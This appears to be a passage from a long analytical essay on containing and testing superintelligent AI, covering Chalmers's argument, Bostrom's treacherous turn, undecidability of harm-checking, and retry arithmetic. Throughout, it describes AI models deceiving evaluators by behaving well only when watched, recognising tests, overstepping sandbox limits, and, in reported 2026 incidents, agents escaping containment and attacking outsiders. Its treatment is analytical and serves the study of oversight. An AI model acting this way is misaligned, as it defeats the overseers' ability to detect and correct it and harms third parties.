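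Nobody has shown that GPT-4o planned any of this. A simpler explanation is that rewarding the answers people prefer favours models they become fond of, whether or not those models have aims of their own. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Liking an AI is also different from being persuaded by it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which matching an AI's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of it without making it more persuasive. Personal data may therefore do more to make people attached to an AI than to make its arguments persuasive. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that personalisation made people more inclined to see an AI as a friend than as a tool.

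The campaigns show that users can press for a machine's continued use for their own reasons, without the first step of Chalmers's argument. They also show that this pressure can temporarily change a company's decision. The request for the weights comes closest to release in Chalmers's sense, because a company cannot take back the copies once it has published a model's weights.

But GPT-4o was a popular product, and its supporters mostly wanted to keep using something they already had. A contained machine that only a few researchers had used would have no such following. The supporters also failed to keep GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had not published the weights when the October article appeared. The case is therefore weak evidence that a public campaign could free a dangerous machine, particularly if the people in charge had good reasons to refuse.

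GPT-4o had learned from human text, but a machine might win supporters without knowing anything about people. Suppose a drug company's machine understands only chemistry and finds a compound that cures a liver disease. Patients with other diseases would want the machine to work on theirs, and they might press the company to give it its own laboratory. Premise 4 would still be true as stated, because the machine would not have chosen the compound for its effect on anyone's opinion. But withholding information about humans would not prevent such a campaign, and the company could avoid it only by keeping the machine's success secret or refusing the patients.

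## Finding out whether a contained machine is benign

The drug company would have less reason to refuse the patients if it knew its machine was benign. Premise 6 assumes that builders can find this out before the machine does anything irreversible.

Chalmers would have the builders watch the machine in many simulated environments before they connect it to our world. Each environment gives an unsafe machine another chance to reveal itself. Suppose that a benign machine never misbehaves, and that an unsafe one visibly misbehaves with probability r in each environment, independently of the others. Once a machine has behaved well in n environments, the odds that it is benign are

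prior odds × 1 / (1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 5% and n is 100, the odds rise by a factor of about 169, so builders who began with even odds would be more than 99% sure. The environments have to differ, because a machine that misbehaves only when it has access to a power station will pass every test set in a medieval village.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that r could be zero for the most dangerous machines. A machine whose aims conflict with ours may work out, while it is still weak, that people will shut it down if it pursues those aims. It would therefore behave well until it was too strong to stop, and then change its behaviour without warning. Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn". Friendly and unfriendly machines both have a reason to behave well while people are deciding whether to release them, so the builders can't tell from good behaviour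 which kind they have. If r is zero, the formula multiplies the odds by one, so the odds stay the same however many environments the builders try.

A long record of success could even mislead people. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter systems prove safer, as when better driverless cars have fewer crashes. People would trust the trend, and it would continue until a machine was clever enough to behave well to deceive them.

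The objection assumes that the machine deceives competently from the first time it has a reason to. A machine that was only beginning to understand its situation might make clumsy attempts to deceive its builders, which would warn them. But if they then adjusted the machine until the clumsy attempts stopped, they might end up with one that hid its attempts better.

Bostrom also describes a treacherous turn that involves no deception. A machine has the goal of making its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this best by being helpful. Once it is more capable, it finds that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain works better. Watching it more closely while it was weak might have revealed nothing wrong.

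### Hiding the audience

A machine has a reason to fake good behavior only if it thinks someone may be watching. If it does not know that it has observers, its behavior is better evidence of its aims. Withholding information about humans could therefore make observation more reliable, as well as making it harder for the machine to persuade people.

The two uses depend on different secrets. To stop a machine from persuading people, builders mainly have to hide what people are like. To test it, they mainly have to hide that anyone is judging it. This is harder, because the machine may only need to suspect it. Let G be what an unsafe machine gains by misbehaving unobserved, L what it loses if somebody sees, and p the probability it assigns to being watched. Good behaviour is the better choice for it when

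p > G / (G + L).

If a machine would lose a hundred times more by being seen misbehaving than it could gain by misbehaving unseen, it should behave well once p, the probability it assigns to being seen, exceeds about 1%. It could assign a probability that high without any evidence of creators, just by considering that they might exist.

Builders can raise this threshold by giving the machine more to gain inside the simulation. If the machine could gain as much as it stood to lose, it would hold back only if it thought someone was more likely than not to be watching. Cannell's final test does something like this by letting an inhabitant choose between its own life and permanent rule over its world. However, a sudden opportunity to rule the world may make a thoughtful inhabitant suspect that it is being watched.

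Withholding information about humans also helps with testing, because a machine that suspects it is being watched can't reliably hide bad behavior unless it knows what its observers disapprove of. Without that information, it might conceal a harmless experiment and carry out a dangerous one in full view. But keeping a machine ignorant of humans, or of being watched, doesn't help if it sincerely serves its sponsor until it discovers that it can produce happiness by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. To catch that, builders would have to test the machine again as its abilities grew.

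### Models that can recognise a test

Today's language models lack this ignorance because their training data includes text about AI systems and the tests that people give them. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, warns, much as Bostrom does, that a system able to deceive and aware of evaluations could appear benign in them and behave differently in use.

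An early sign that models can notice they are being tested came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus, asked to find a sentence in a long text, remarked that someone might have put it there to test its attention. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recount this case in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) and describe the first systematic measurement, which Needham and others published in 2025. Needham's team asked nine leading models to judge whether each of 1,000 transcripts, drawn from 61 sources, came from a test or from real use.

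The measure was AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose that somebody draws one test transcript and one real transcript at random, and that s is the score a model gives each for looking like a test. Then

AUROC = P(s_test > s_real) + ½ P(s_test = s_real).

A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the test higher scores 1. The best score in the 2025 study was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

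Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and a different method. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions from a list of 20 that best brought out its ability to tell tests from real use. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. Using the same questions for every model had underestimated some models by up to 0.08. They also found that the choice of real conversations could bias the results. All the models rated conversations written by one version of Claude as more like real use than those written by other models, so they were partly responding to the writer's style.

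After a partial correction for this, the twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went within months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly as much as American models.

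These scores measure how well a model can tell whether a transcript comes from a test when asked, not how often it considers this unprompted or what it does as a result. Even the best of the twelve would rank about one pair in nine wrongly. An unsafe model with that accuracy, waiting for real use before it misbehaved, might sometimes mistake a test for real use. If it recognised nine tests out of ten and behaved well in those, r in the earlier example would fall from 5% to 0.5%, and builders would need about 1,000 environments instead of 100 to be equally confident. A model that misbehaved only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it would raise the number of environments needed much further.

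### Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which has stronger safeguards against misuse and is available to everyone.

The company's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes a measure of how often awareness of a test affects what the model does. In an automated audit, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that reached this level:

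| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 through an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

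The figures of 43% and 96% don't establish a rise, because one counts awareness only when it influenced a choice, while the other counts any occurrence of the thought. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites an older figure that uses yet another measure. Anthropic found that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts. The table shows the trend more clearly because Anthropic applied one measure to several models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 acknowledges, as a limitation of its case for safety, that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

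### Why suspecting a test is not the same as acting on it

A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, just as someone who wonders whether a shop has a security camera may still pay because they are honest. Anthropic asks for this in the written principles it trains Claude on. Claude may mention its suspicion, but it should behave consistently, as if the consequences may be real.

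The 96% figure also lacks a comparison with real use. If the model wondered whether it was being tested just as often while helping an accountant, it could not use that thought to tell tests from ordinary work and behave well only in tests. The figure would be much more worrying if the model almost never wondered this during ordinary work.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave worse as a result. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its test. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. A model that believes this may do things it would not otherwise do, but it may also be using the belief as a poor excuse for something it would have done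 anyway. The researchers found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would suffer. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to believe it is in a simulation.

Good behaviour is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The newer models may have been better trained, or they may have known they were being evaluated, and their record would look the same in either case.

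An experiment could test whether a model behaves differently when it knows it is being tested by changing that awareness while keeping the task the same. Li and colleagues list several studies in which researchers strengthened or removed the internal activity associated with awareness of a test, and safety-relevant behaviour changed. Awareness therefore affects behaviour in at least some models. cheema objects that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of the size or direction of this effect. A model could score 6 because it decided to behave better for the examiner, or because it decided to skip a step that seemed pointless in an exercise.

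Anthropic still rates the risk from the model's misalignment as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. That may well be right, but the testing lacks the benefit that information containment was supposed to bring, because the model often suspects it is being watched and was trained on a great deal of text about what its builders want.

### A checker for every program

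Builders might examine a machine's program instead of its behavior and prove that the machine will never harm anyone. The proof would hold whether or not the machine knew that people were watching. Alfonseca and colleagues showed that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will harm anyone.

They treat a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the result. Containing it requires two further programs:

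- **Harm(R, D)** returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. It must always finish and always be right.
- **Control(R, D)** consults Harm. It blocks R if the answer is TRUE and lets it run if the answer is FALSE.

"Containment" here means a filter that stops every harmful run and permits every harmless one. This is different from keeping a machine in a sealed room.

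The proof depends on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program T, started on input I, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this correctly in every case. Suppose a program called Halt could. Somebody could then write a contrary program that reads the text of any program, uses Halt to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. If the contrary program is given its own text, it stops exactly when it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so Halt cannot exist.

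Alfonseca and colleagues turn any halting question into a question about harm by means of a program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people and takes a finite time.

The first step hurts nobody, because T runs in isolation. The program reaches the second step only if T stops. Therefore

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T stops on I.

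Anyone who had a working Harm could use it to solve the halting problem. Since Turing showed that nobody can, Harm cannot exist either.

For example, T might go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. To decide whether HaltHarm is dangerous in this case, the checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true. A checker that worked for all programs would have to settle every mathematical question of this type.

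To apply the theorem to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program on any input and that its language contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general. By a related result, Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what that program computes. From this they infer that people may not even be able to tell when a machine has become superintelligent.

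### Proving one machine safe

The theorem concerns a checker that has to be right about all programs and inputs, but builders only need to be right about their own machine, and they can choose one that is easier to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very simple theoretical computers that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021, the researchers noted that about 40 machines with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof and confirmed that the long-standing record holder, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the true busy beaver. The general problem is undecidable, but people solved every case of that size, some with arguments made for a single machine.

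Engineers can also prove that useful software has certain properties. In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. They wrote it mostly in C, a language in which people can also write programs that nobody could verify. They succeeded because they designed seL4 with the proof in mind.

Alfonseca and colleagues mention that such verification is used in train scheduling. They think it cannot help with superintelligence, because a machine meant to tackle epidemics, poverty and climate change needs a fully general language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. This is a good reason to expect verification to be hard for a machine with such ambitious tasks, but it is an engineering judgement that does not follow from the theorem. It also may not apply to narrower machines, such as one that only searches for mathematical proofs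 and so needs no sensors.

Besides picking out one machine, the builders have to restrict its design. If the machine will run any program a user gives it, deciding whether it is safe on every input would require solving the halting problem. One possible restriction is a time limit, since anyone can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps in isolation.

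The greater difficulty is that nobody has an exact definition of harm to humans that a proof could use, whereas the seL4 team could write down exactly what their program was supposed to do. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that Harm can apply such a definition, and show that the task would be impossible even then. Builders might prove narrower statements, such as that a machine never sends a message longer than 10 bits, and then argue less formally that a machine restricted in this way is safe. For a large neural network with no readable specification, they may be unable to prove even a useful narrow statement about its aims.

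### Refusing what nobody can verify

Builders can also use a checker that approves a machine only if it finds a proof of safety before a deadline, and otherwise rejects it. Such a checker always finishes, and it never approves a harmful machine if its definition of harm is right. The theorem doesn't apply to this checker because it rejects some harmless machines, which Control is not allowed to do. Drug regulators similarly have no method for classifying every possible molecule, so they keep a drug off the market until its maker has provided enough evidence.

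Alfonseca and colleagues say that people who settle for approximate answers will face an error rate that may be very small but is never zero. This is true of errors overall, but a checker that rejects every machine it is unsure about errs only on the safe side, by rejecting machines that would have been useful. If it can prove almost nothing about capable machines, it will reject nearly all of them, and a competitor with lower standards may release one anyway.

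Isolation alone does not require anyone to predict what the machine would do. The proof itself assumes that isolation works, because its first step is harmless only if a program cut off from the outside world cannot hurt people. Computability theory has no bearing on whether builders can isolate a real machine, which depends on the premises about physical effectors and influence on observers. Yampolskiy's policy of never releasing the machine is therefore compatible with the theorem. Chalmers wants to release some machines eventually, so he needs evidence about each of those, but not a method that works for every machine.

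## Going slowly and trying again

If builders reject every machine they cannot show to be safe, they need time to make another and some reason to expect it to be better. Premise 6 assumes they have both. Chalmers hoped to gain the time by making the machines reluctant to hurry.

### A slow intelligence explosion

In an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent successor. Chalmers describes how fast this could go. Suppose that the first machine takes two years to design the next, and that every new machine thinks twice as fast as the one before. The second design takes a year, the third takes six months, and the whole series fits into

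2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The tenth design takes about a day and a half. Chalmers accepts that physical limits would eventually stop the series, but people who wanted to examine each generation before the next one was designed would fall behind long before then.

Chalmers's remedy is to give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems. People study them and decide whether to continue. If they do, they create related systems that will design more intelligent ones. The more intelligent systems start with the same aversion, so people can study them in turn. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and thinks it very far from foolproof, but likely to slow the explosion and perhaps to improve the odds of a good outcome. His later reply lists a decision not to create successors among the "motivational defeaters" that would stop superintelligence from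 arriving. In the cautious version, people lift this defeater for one generation at a time.

A machine's aversion to creating successors is itself a value, so builders who are unsure of the machine's other values cannot be sure of this one. The aversion might also fail in a crisis like the one Chalmers imagines, in which saving the world requires a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. The machine should dislike only creating further systems itself, because if it disliked anyone creating them, it would have a reason to obstruct its builders. Builders also have to leave out the aversion before a machine will design the next generation, so the machine that does this is never quite the one that people studied.

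How much people can learn about the next generation of machines from the current one depends partly on whether greater intelligence changes a machine's values. David Hume thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values. Immanuel Kant thought that a fully rational being would also be moral. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence makes a machine more rational, then a more intelligent machine might reject its predecessor's values in favour of better ones, and an intelligence explosion would bring a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume. On Hume's view, builders cannot count on a machine becoming kinder as it becomes more intelligent, but greater intelligence alone gives it no reason to abandon good values either.

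### What a second attempt requires

Time is only useful to the builders if they can learn from a failure and act on what they learn. A second attempt has five requirements:

1. Somebody notices that the first machine is unsafe.
2. People survive the failure and can still build machines afterwards.
3. They can stop the machine.
4. The next machine differs from it in the right way.
5. Nobody else releases an unsafe machine in the meantime.

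OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an ordinary example. The company allowed limited internal use of a model trained to work on a single task for a long time. When it saw new kinds of failure that its existing tests had missed, it paused access, built new tests from the failures and used what it had learned to improve the model's training. The company found these failures because people were using the model. That works well when failures do little harm, but with a superintelligence it could be too late by the time a failure is found.

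When a machine fails, its builders have to give the next one different aims, but they can easily change something else instead. Kumar and Garrabrant warned that if builders adjust a machine until it stops failing a test, they may end up with one whose faults the test can't detect. Builders need to know why the machine failed, and finding that out takes longer than detecting the failure.

### The arithmetic of retrying

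Suppose half of all attempts produce a benign machine, every benign machine passes the test, and the test catches 90% of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 attempts, 50 benign machines and 5 unsafe ones pass. Builders who retry until a machine passes will release an unsafe one 5 times in 55, or about 9% of the time. If only a tenth of attempts produce a benign machine, 10 benign machines and 9 unsafe ones pass, and the builders will release an unsafe one 9 times in 19, or about 47% of the time.

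More generally, let b be the share of attempts that are benign and c the share of unsafe machines that the test catches. Then

P(unsafe | passed) = (1 − b)(1 − c) / [b + (1 − b)(1 − c)].

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. Another attempt makes it more likely that some machine will pass, but it does not make that machine any more likely to be benign. If a tenth of attempts produce a benign machine, builders who try once have a 10% chance of releasing a benign machine, a 9% chance of releasing an unsafe one and an 81% chance of releasing nothing. If they will try up to ten times, the chances are 46%, 42% and 12%. The extra attempts make the safe outcome of releasing nothing much less likely, and a released machine is still almost as likely to be unsafe as benign.

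Better tests do change the odds, as the table shows. Each figure is the chance that the released machine is unsafe.

| Share of attempts that are benign | Test catches 90% | Test catches 99% | Test catches 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 50% | 9% |

Builders can also improve the odds by learning from their failures, which raises the share of benign attempts. Raising that share from one in ten to one in two helps about as much as replacing a 90% test with a 99% test. Giving the same test twice helps only if a malign machine that passed the first time might fail the second. A machine that passed because it recognised the test will probably recognise it again.

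Testing has its own danger. Suppose that each unsafe machine has a 1% chance of doing irreversible harm while people are testing it. With a tenth of attempts benign and the 90% test, the chance that this happens before any machine is ready for release is

0.009 / (0.009 + 0.1 + 0.0891) ≈ 4.5%,

where the three terms in the denominator are the chances, on any one attempt, of harm during testing, a benign release and an unsafe release. With half of attempts benign, the chance of harm during testing is only about 0.9%, because the builders rarely have to test many machines.

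A stricter test raises the chance of irreversible harm during testing, because the builders reject more unsafe machines and go on to test others. If the test catches 99% of unsafe machines, that chance rises from 4.5% to 7.6%. The total chance of a bad outcome still falls, from about 50% to 15%, but half of the remaining risk now comes from testing, so the outcome depends more on how well the machines are contained while they are tested.

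### The first critical try

The 1% figure assumes that unsafe machines are usually harmless while people test them. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, rejects that assumption for any machine above a certain level of ability. It argues that people can learn from their mistakes with less able machines, but that an unsafe machine above that level kills everybody, so people have to succeed on the "first critical try". If the chance that an unsafe machine does irreversible harm during testing is 100% instead of 1%, and a tenth of attempts are benign, people have a 90% chance of dying at the first attempt, however good the test is.

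Yudkowsky thinks the problem could be solved in principle. If people could go back four years after every catastrophe and try again, he writes, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. People could also learn a great deal from weaker machines. But he worries that some problems will first appear in machines already too dangerous to experiment on, and that others will return after people have apparently fixed them. One such problem is a machine that deceives its programmers by behaving better than it otherwise would. If deception is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the other problems will appear only after it does. To prepare for these later problems, people would have to predict them, produce them deliberately in weaker machines, and find solutions that still worked in stronger ones.

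He also doubts that containment could make the critical try survivable. He thinks a machine much more intelligent than people could probably escape if it could produce outputs that people look at, especially in the real world, where somebody has trained it on the Internet instead of keeping it ignorant of where it came from. So he seems to allow that ignorance would make escape somewhat harder, though he clearly does not expect any developer to try keeping a machine ignorant.

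Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair once it has left.

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano agreed that people must succeed on the first critical try, but denied that this prevents them from learning beforehand. In his view, researchers can study small models of the same failures, set standards that their tools do not yet meet, and work much as they do in other sciences. But nothing forces them to finish this work. Designers cannot go ahead with an aircraft that will not fly, whereas a company could build a superintelligence without having solved the safety problem. Christiano therefore thought the lack of a second chance made the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for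 science.

The disagreement depends on how well lessons from weak machines apply to strong ones, and recent models provide evidence for both sides. They already recognise many tests as tests, at a stage when people can still study them and survive the results. This is the sort of early warning Christiano had in mind. But it is also an early sign of the deception problem, and it makes the next round of lessons less reliable.

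Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, had been more confident than either of them. He was answering *Superintelligence*, in which Bostrom urged people to delay human-level AI until they knew how to control it. Agar granted that a superintelligence bent on exterminating us would probably succeed. But this danger would justify delay only if progress in AI were likely to produce such a machine, and he thought it was not.

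His reason was that computers had become good at representing the world long before they were good at acting in it. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a visit there. Agar expected machines to become capable agents gradually, so the first malevolent ones would be clumsy. If a machine built to study the causes of cancer formed the goal of giving people cancer, it would start recommending tobacco and sunbeds, which people would notice. Programmers would then rewrite the code responsible and try again. He expected people to get plenty of "do overs", and thought that delaying AI research would also delay the solution.

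Agar compared solving the control problem to extending the range of electric cars. Nobody in 2016 could build a battery that would take a car 600 kilometres, but the trend gave good reason to expect one. The comparison fails because a car's range is easy to measure, while nobody has a reliable way to measure whether a machine is benign. Developers also can't correct a modern system by rewriting the offending lines of code, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote. They train the system further and test it again instead. Agar was right, though, that capable agents would arrive gradually and that developers would have many chances to correct them.

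### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and took part in an attack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the attack on 20 July and moved to shut the agents down. It later acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia.

The company then paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. It was training and testing on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved before it went further. This resembles Chalmers's cautious explosion, except that the company, not the machine, was reluctant to proceed.

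OpenAI also isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not pass this cost on to customers.

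These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training and testing reached the Internet without permission. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models altogether. The company promised to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further. The pause ended on 1 October. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that the company's kill switch failed.

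Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported on 23 October that OpenAI's most advanced models would no longer have Internet access during training. This restores part of the order that Chalmers recommended, in which people study a machine before they connect it to anything. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the Internet, and that a research model's output stops within 35 seconds when somebody orders a halt.

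Thirty-five seconds is quick enough for a model that works at roughly the speed of today's systems. For a mind like Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than his guards, that would be more than a year, and the 30 minutes that staff have to assess an alert would be 57 years.

The two incidents are some evidence that retrying works. The July attack involved hundreds of agents, while in September OpenAI reported a single agent that did little with its access. But the September report may be incomplete, because the research firm Transluce said it found signs that an OpenAI agent tried to attack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend. Premise 6 also requires the machines to improve, and a company that repairs the container after each escape learns mainly about containers. OpenAI says it now also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and uses its methods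 for producing it at more stages.

Both failures were survivable because the agents were nowhere near able to overpower people. The incidents show that a company can notice a failure, stop and make changes, sometimes after outsiders have been harmed, but they don't test what Yudkowsky predicts for more powerful machines.

### Fewer failures, or fewer visible ones

Anthropic tested several of its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and counted how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The difference between the last two is too small to mean much, but the drop from 39% is the best available sign that developers can make a later model behave better than an earlier one.

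The caveat is that Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Let u be the share of such situations in which a model would overstep its limits if it thought nobody was testing it, and v the chance that it would do the same in a test. The test then measures

failure rate = u × v.

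The rate fell by a factor of about 12.6. If v stayed the same, the model's conduct improved by that factor. If u stayed the same, the model only became better at behaving well in tests, and its conduct in real use did not improve. The actual improvement could be anywhere between these two. The difference matters for retrying because a higher share of benign machines lowers the chance of releasing an unsafe one, while a worse test raises it.

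A rate of 3.1% is also not low for a system that does a great deal of work. If each situation were independent, a model would have a 96% chance of overstepping at least once in 100 of them. Ordinary work presumably offers fewer opportunities to overstep than a deliberately weakened sandbox, and many oversteps would do no damage, but a single one might be enough for a contained superintelligence to escape.

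### How long to wait

Bostrom, whose call for delay Agar had criticised, has since examined how long a delay should last. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes that they have 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if it went well and cured ageing. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, then launching it immediately increases their life expectancy when

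(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

Bostrom compares launching now with never launching, but he does not conclude that people should launch now. Waiting makes the machine safer, although people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. In many versions of his model, the best plan is to move quickly until the machine exists and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He expects safety work to progress fastest just after the machine exists, because researchers can then study the real system in constrained environments and with its help. Containment would be most useful during this pause.

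One version of the model includes repeated tests. People initially consider seven risks of catastrophe equally likely: 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, which average 50%. A system with risk r fails a test with probability r. If people ran a test straight away, a pass would lower their estimate to about 20%, and a second pass would lower it to about 12%. In Bostrom's version, people also make the system safer between tests. The best launch date then depends on the results, coming early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that such tests are useful only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

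The model assumes that a riskier system fails tests more often. If a dangerous system could recognise the tests, a string of passes would lead people to launch it too early.

The best timing also depends on whose interests count. In a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he left out the perspective that gives weight to future generations, and that finding the best timing overall would require considering other factors too. A 97% risk of extinction is much harder to justify if the loss includes everyone who might have been born later. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

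### Rivals who do not wait

All of these calculations assume that one builder decides when to stop, but several companies and countries are building advanced AI. At the US military academy at West Point, Chalmers discussed whether the American government might try to prevent AI because of the risk of an intelligence explosion. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

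Yudkowsky guesses that five other groups will be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. That may be less time than careful retrying takes. Suppose each attempt takes six months and one in ten produces a benign machine. Builders using the 90% test would need an average of 5.3 attempts, or 2.6 years, to get a machine that passes. With the 99% test they would need 9.2 attempts, or 4.6 years. Using a stricter test therefore makes it more likely that another group finishes first.

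It might not be enough for every builder to be careful, either. If five builders independently use the 99% test, and each has an 8% chance of releasing an unsafe machine, the chance that at least one does so is about 35%. A benign superintelligence released early might protect people from a later unsafe one, which is why Chalmers wanted a good one out first, but one that stays in its box protects nobody outside it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about machines that are safe only because they are weak. He writes that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does not stop another laboratory from building something lethal.

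Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused for the first time, Anthropic saw no need to do the same, saying its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Both companies were delaying some releases or offering new models to selected partners first, but neither was stopping. The leading companies had signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. A two-week pause is probably too short for a company to lose its position, so it is weak evidence of what a company would do if its tests kept failing for years.

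Governments could make everyone wait to build advanced AI. Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on it, on the computing infrastructure that supports it and on research into better algorithms. A ban would give people as much time as they wanted, but they would still face a first critical try when it ended.

Bostrom lists ways in which a pause could backfire. The work might move to less scrupulous builders or into secret military programmes. Enforcing the pause might require an oppressive system of control. If people stopped training new models but kept improving chips and algorithms, AI could advance abruptly when the pause ended. A pause that came too early might also leave people unwilling to accept a later one when it mattered. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, but most of them apply less to a short pause by a single builder that has already finished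 its machine. Bostrom favours this kind of pause, and containment requires it.

### The machines set aside

Builders who retry also have to decide what to do with the machines that fail. If one attempt in ten is benign, they set aside an average of about four machines before one passes the 90% test, and about eight with the 99% test. What happens to these machines matters morally if they are conscious. Each attempt might also be a simulated world with a population, and Chalmers writes that switching such a world off would be "a form of genocide".

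Nobody can yet establish whether a machine is conscious. Chalmers thinks a system organised like a brain would be conscious, whatever it was made of. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block lean towards the view that consciousness requires biology. A machine very unlike a brain is harder to judge on either view, so the builders would discard each one without knowing whether it was conscious.

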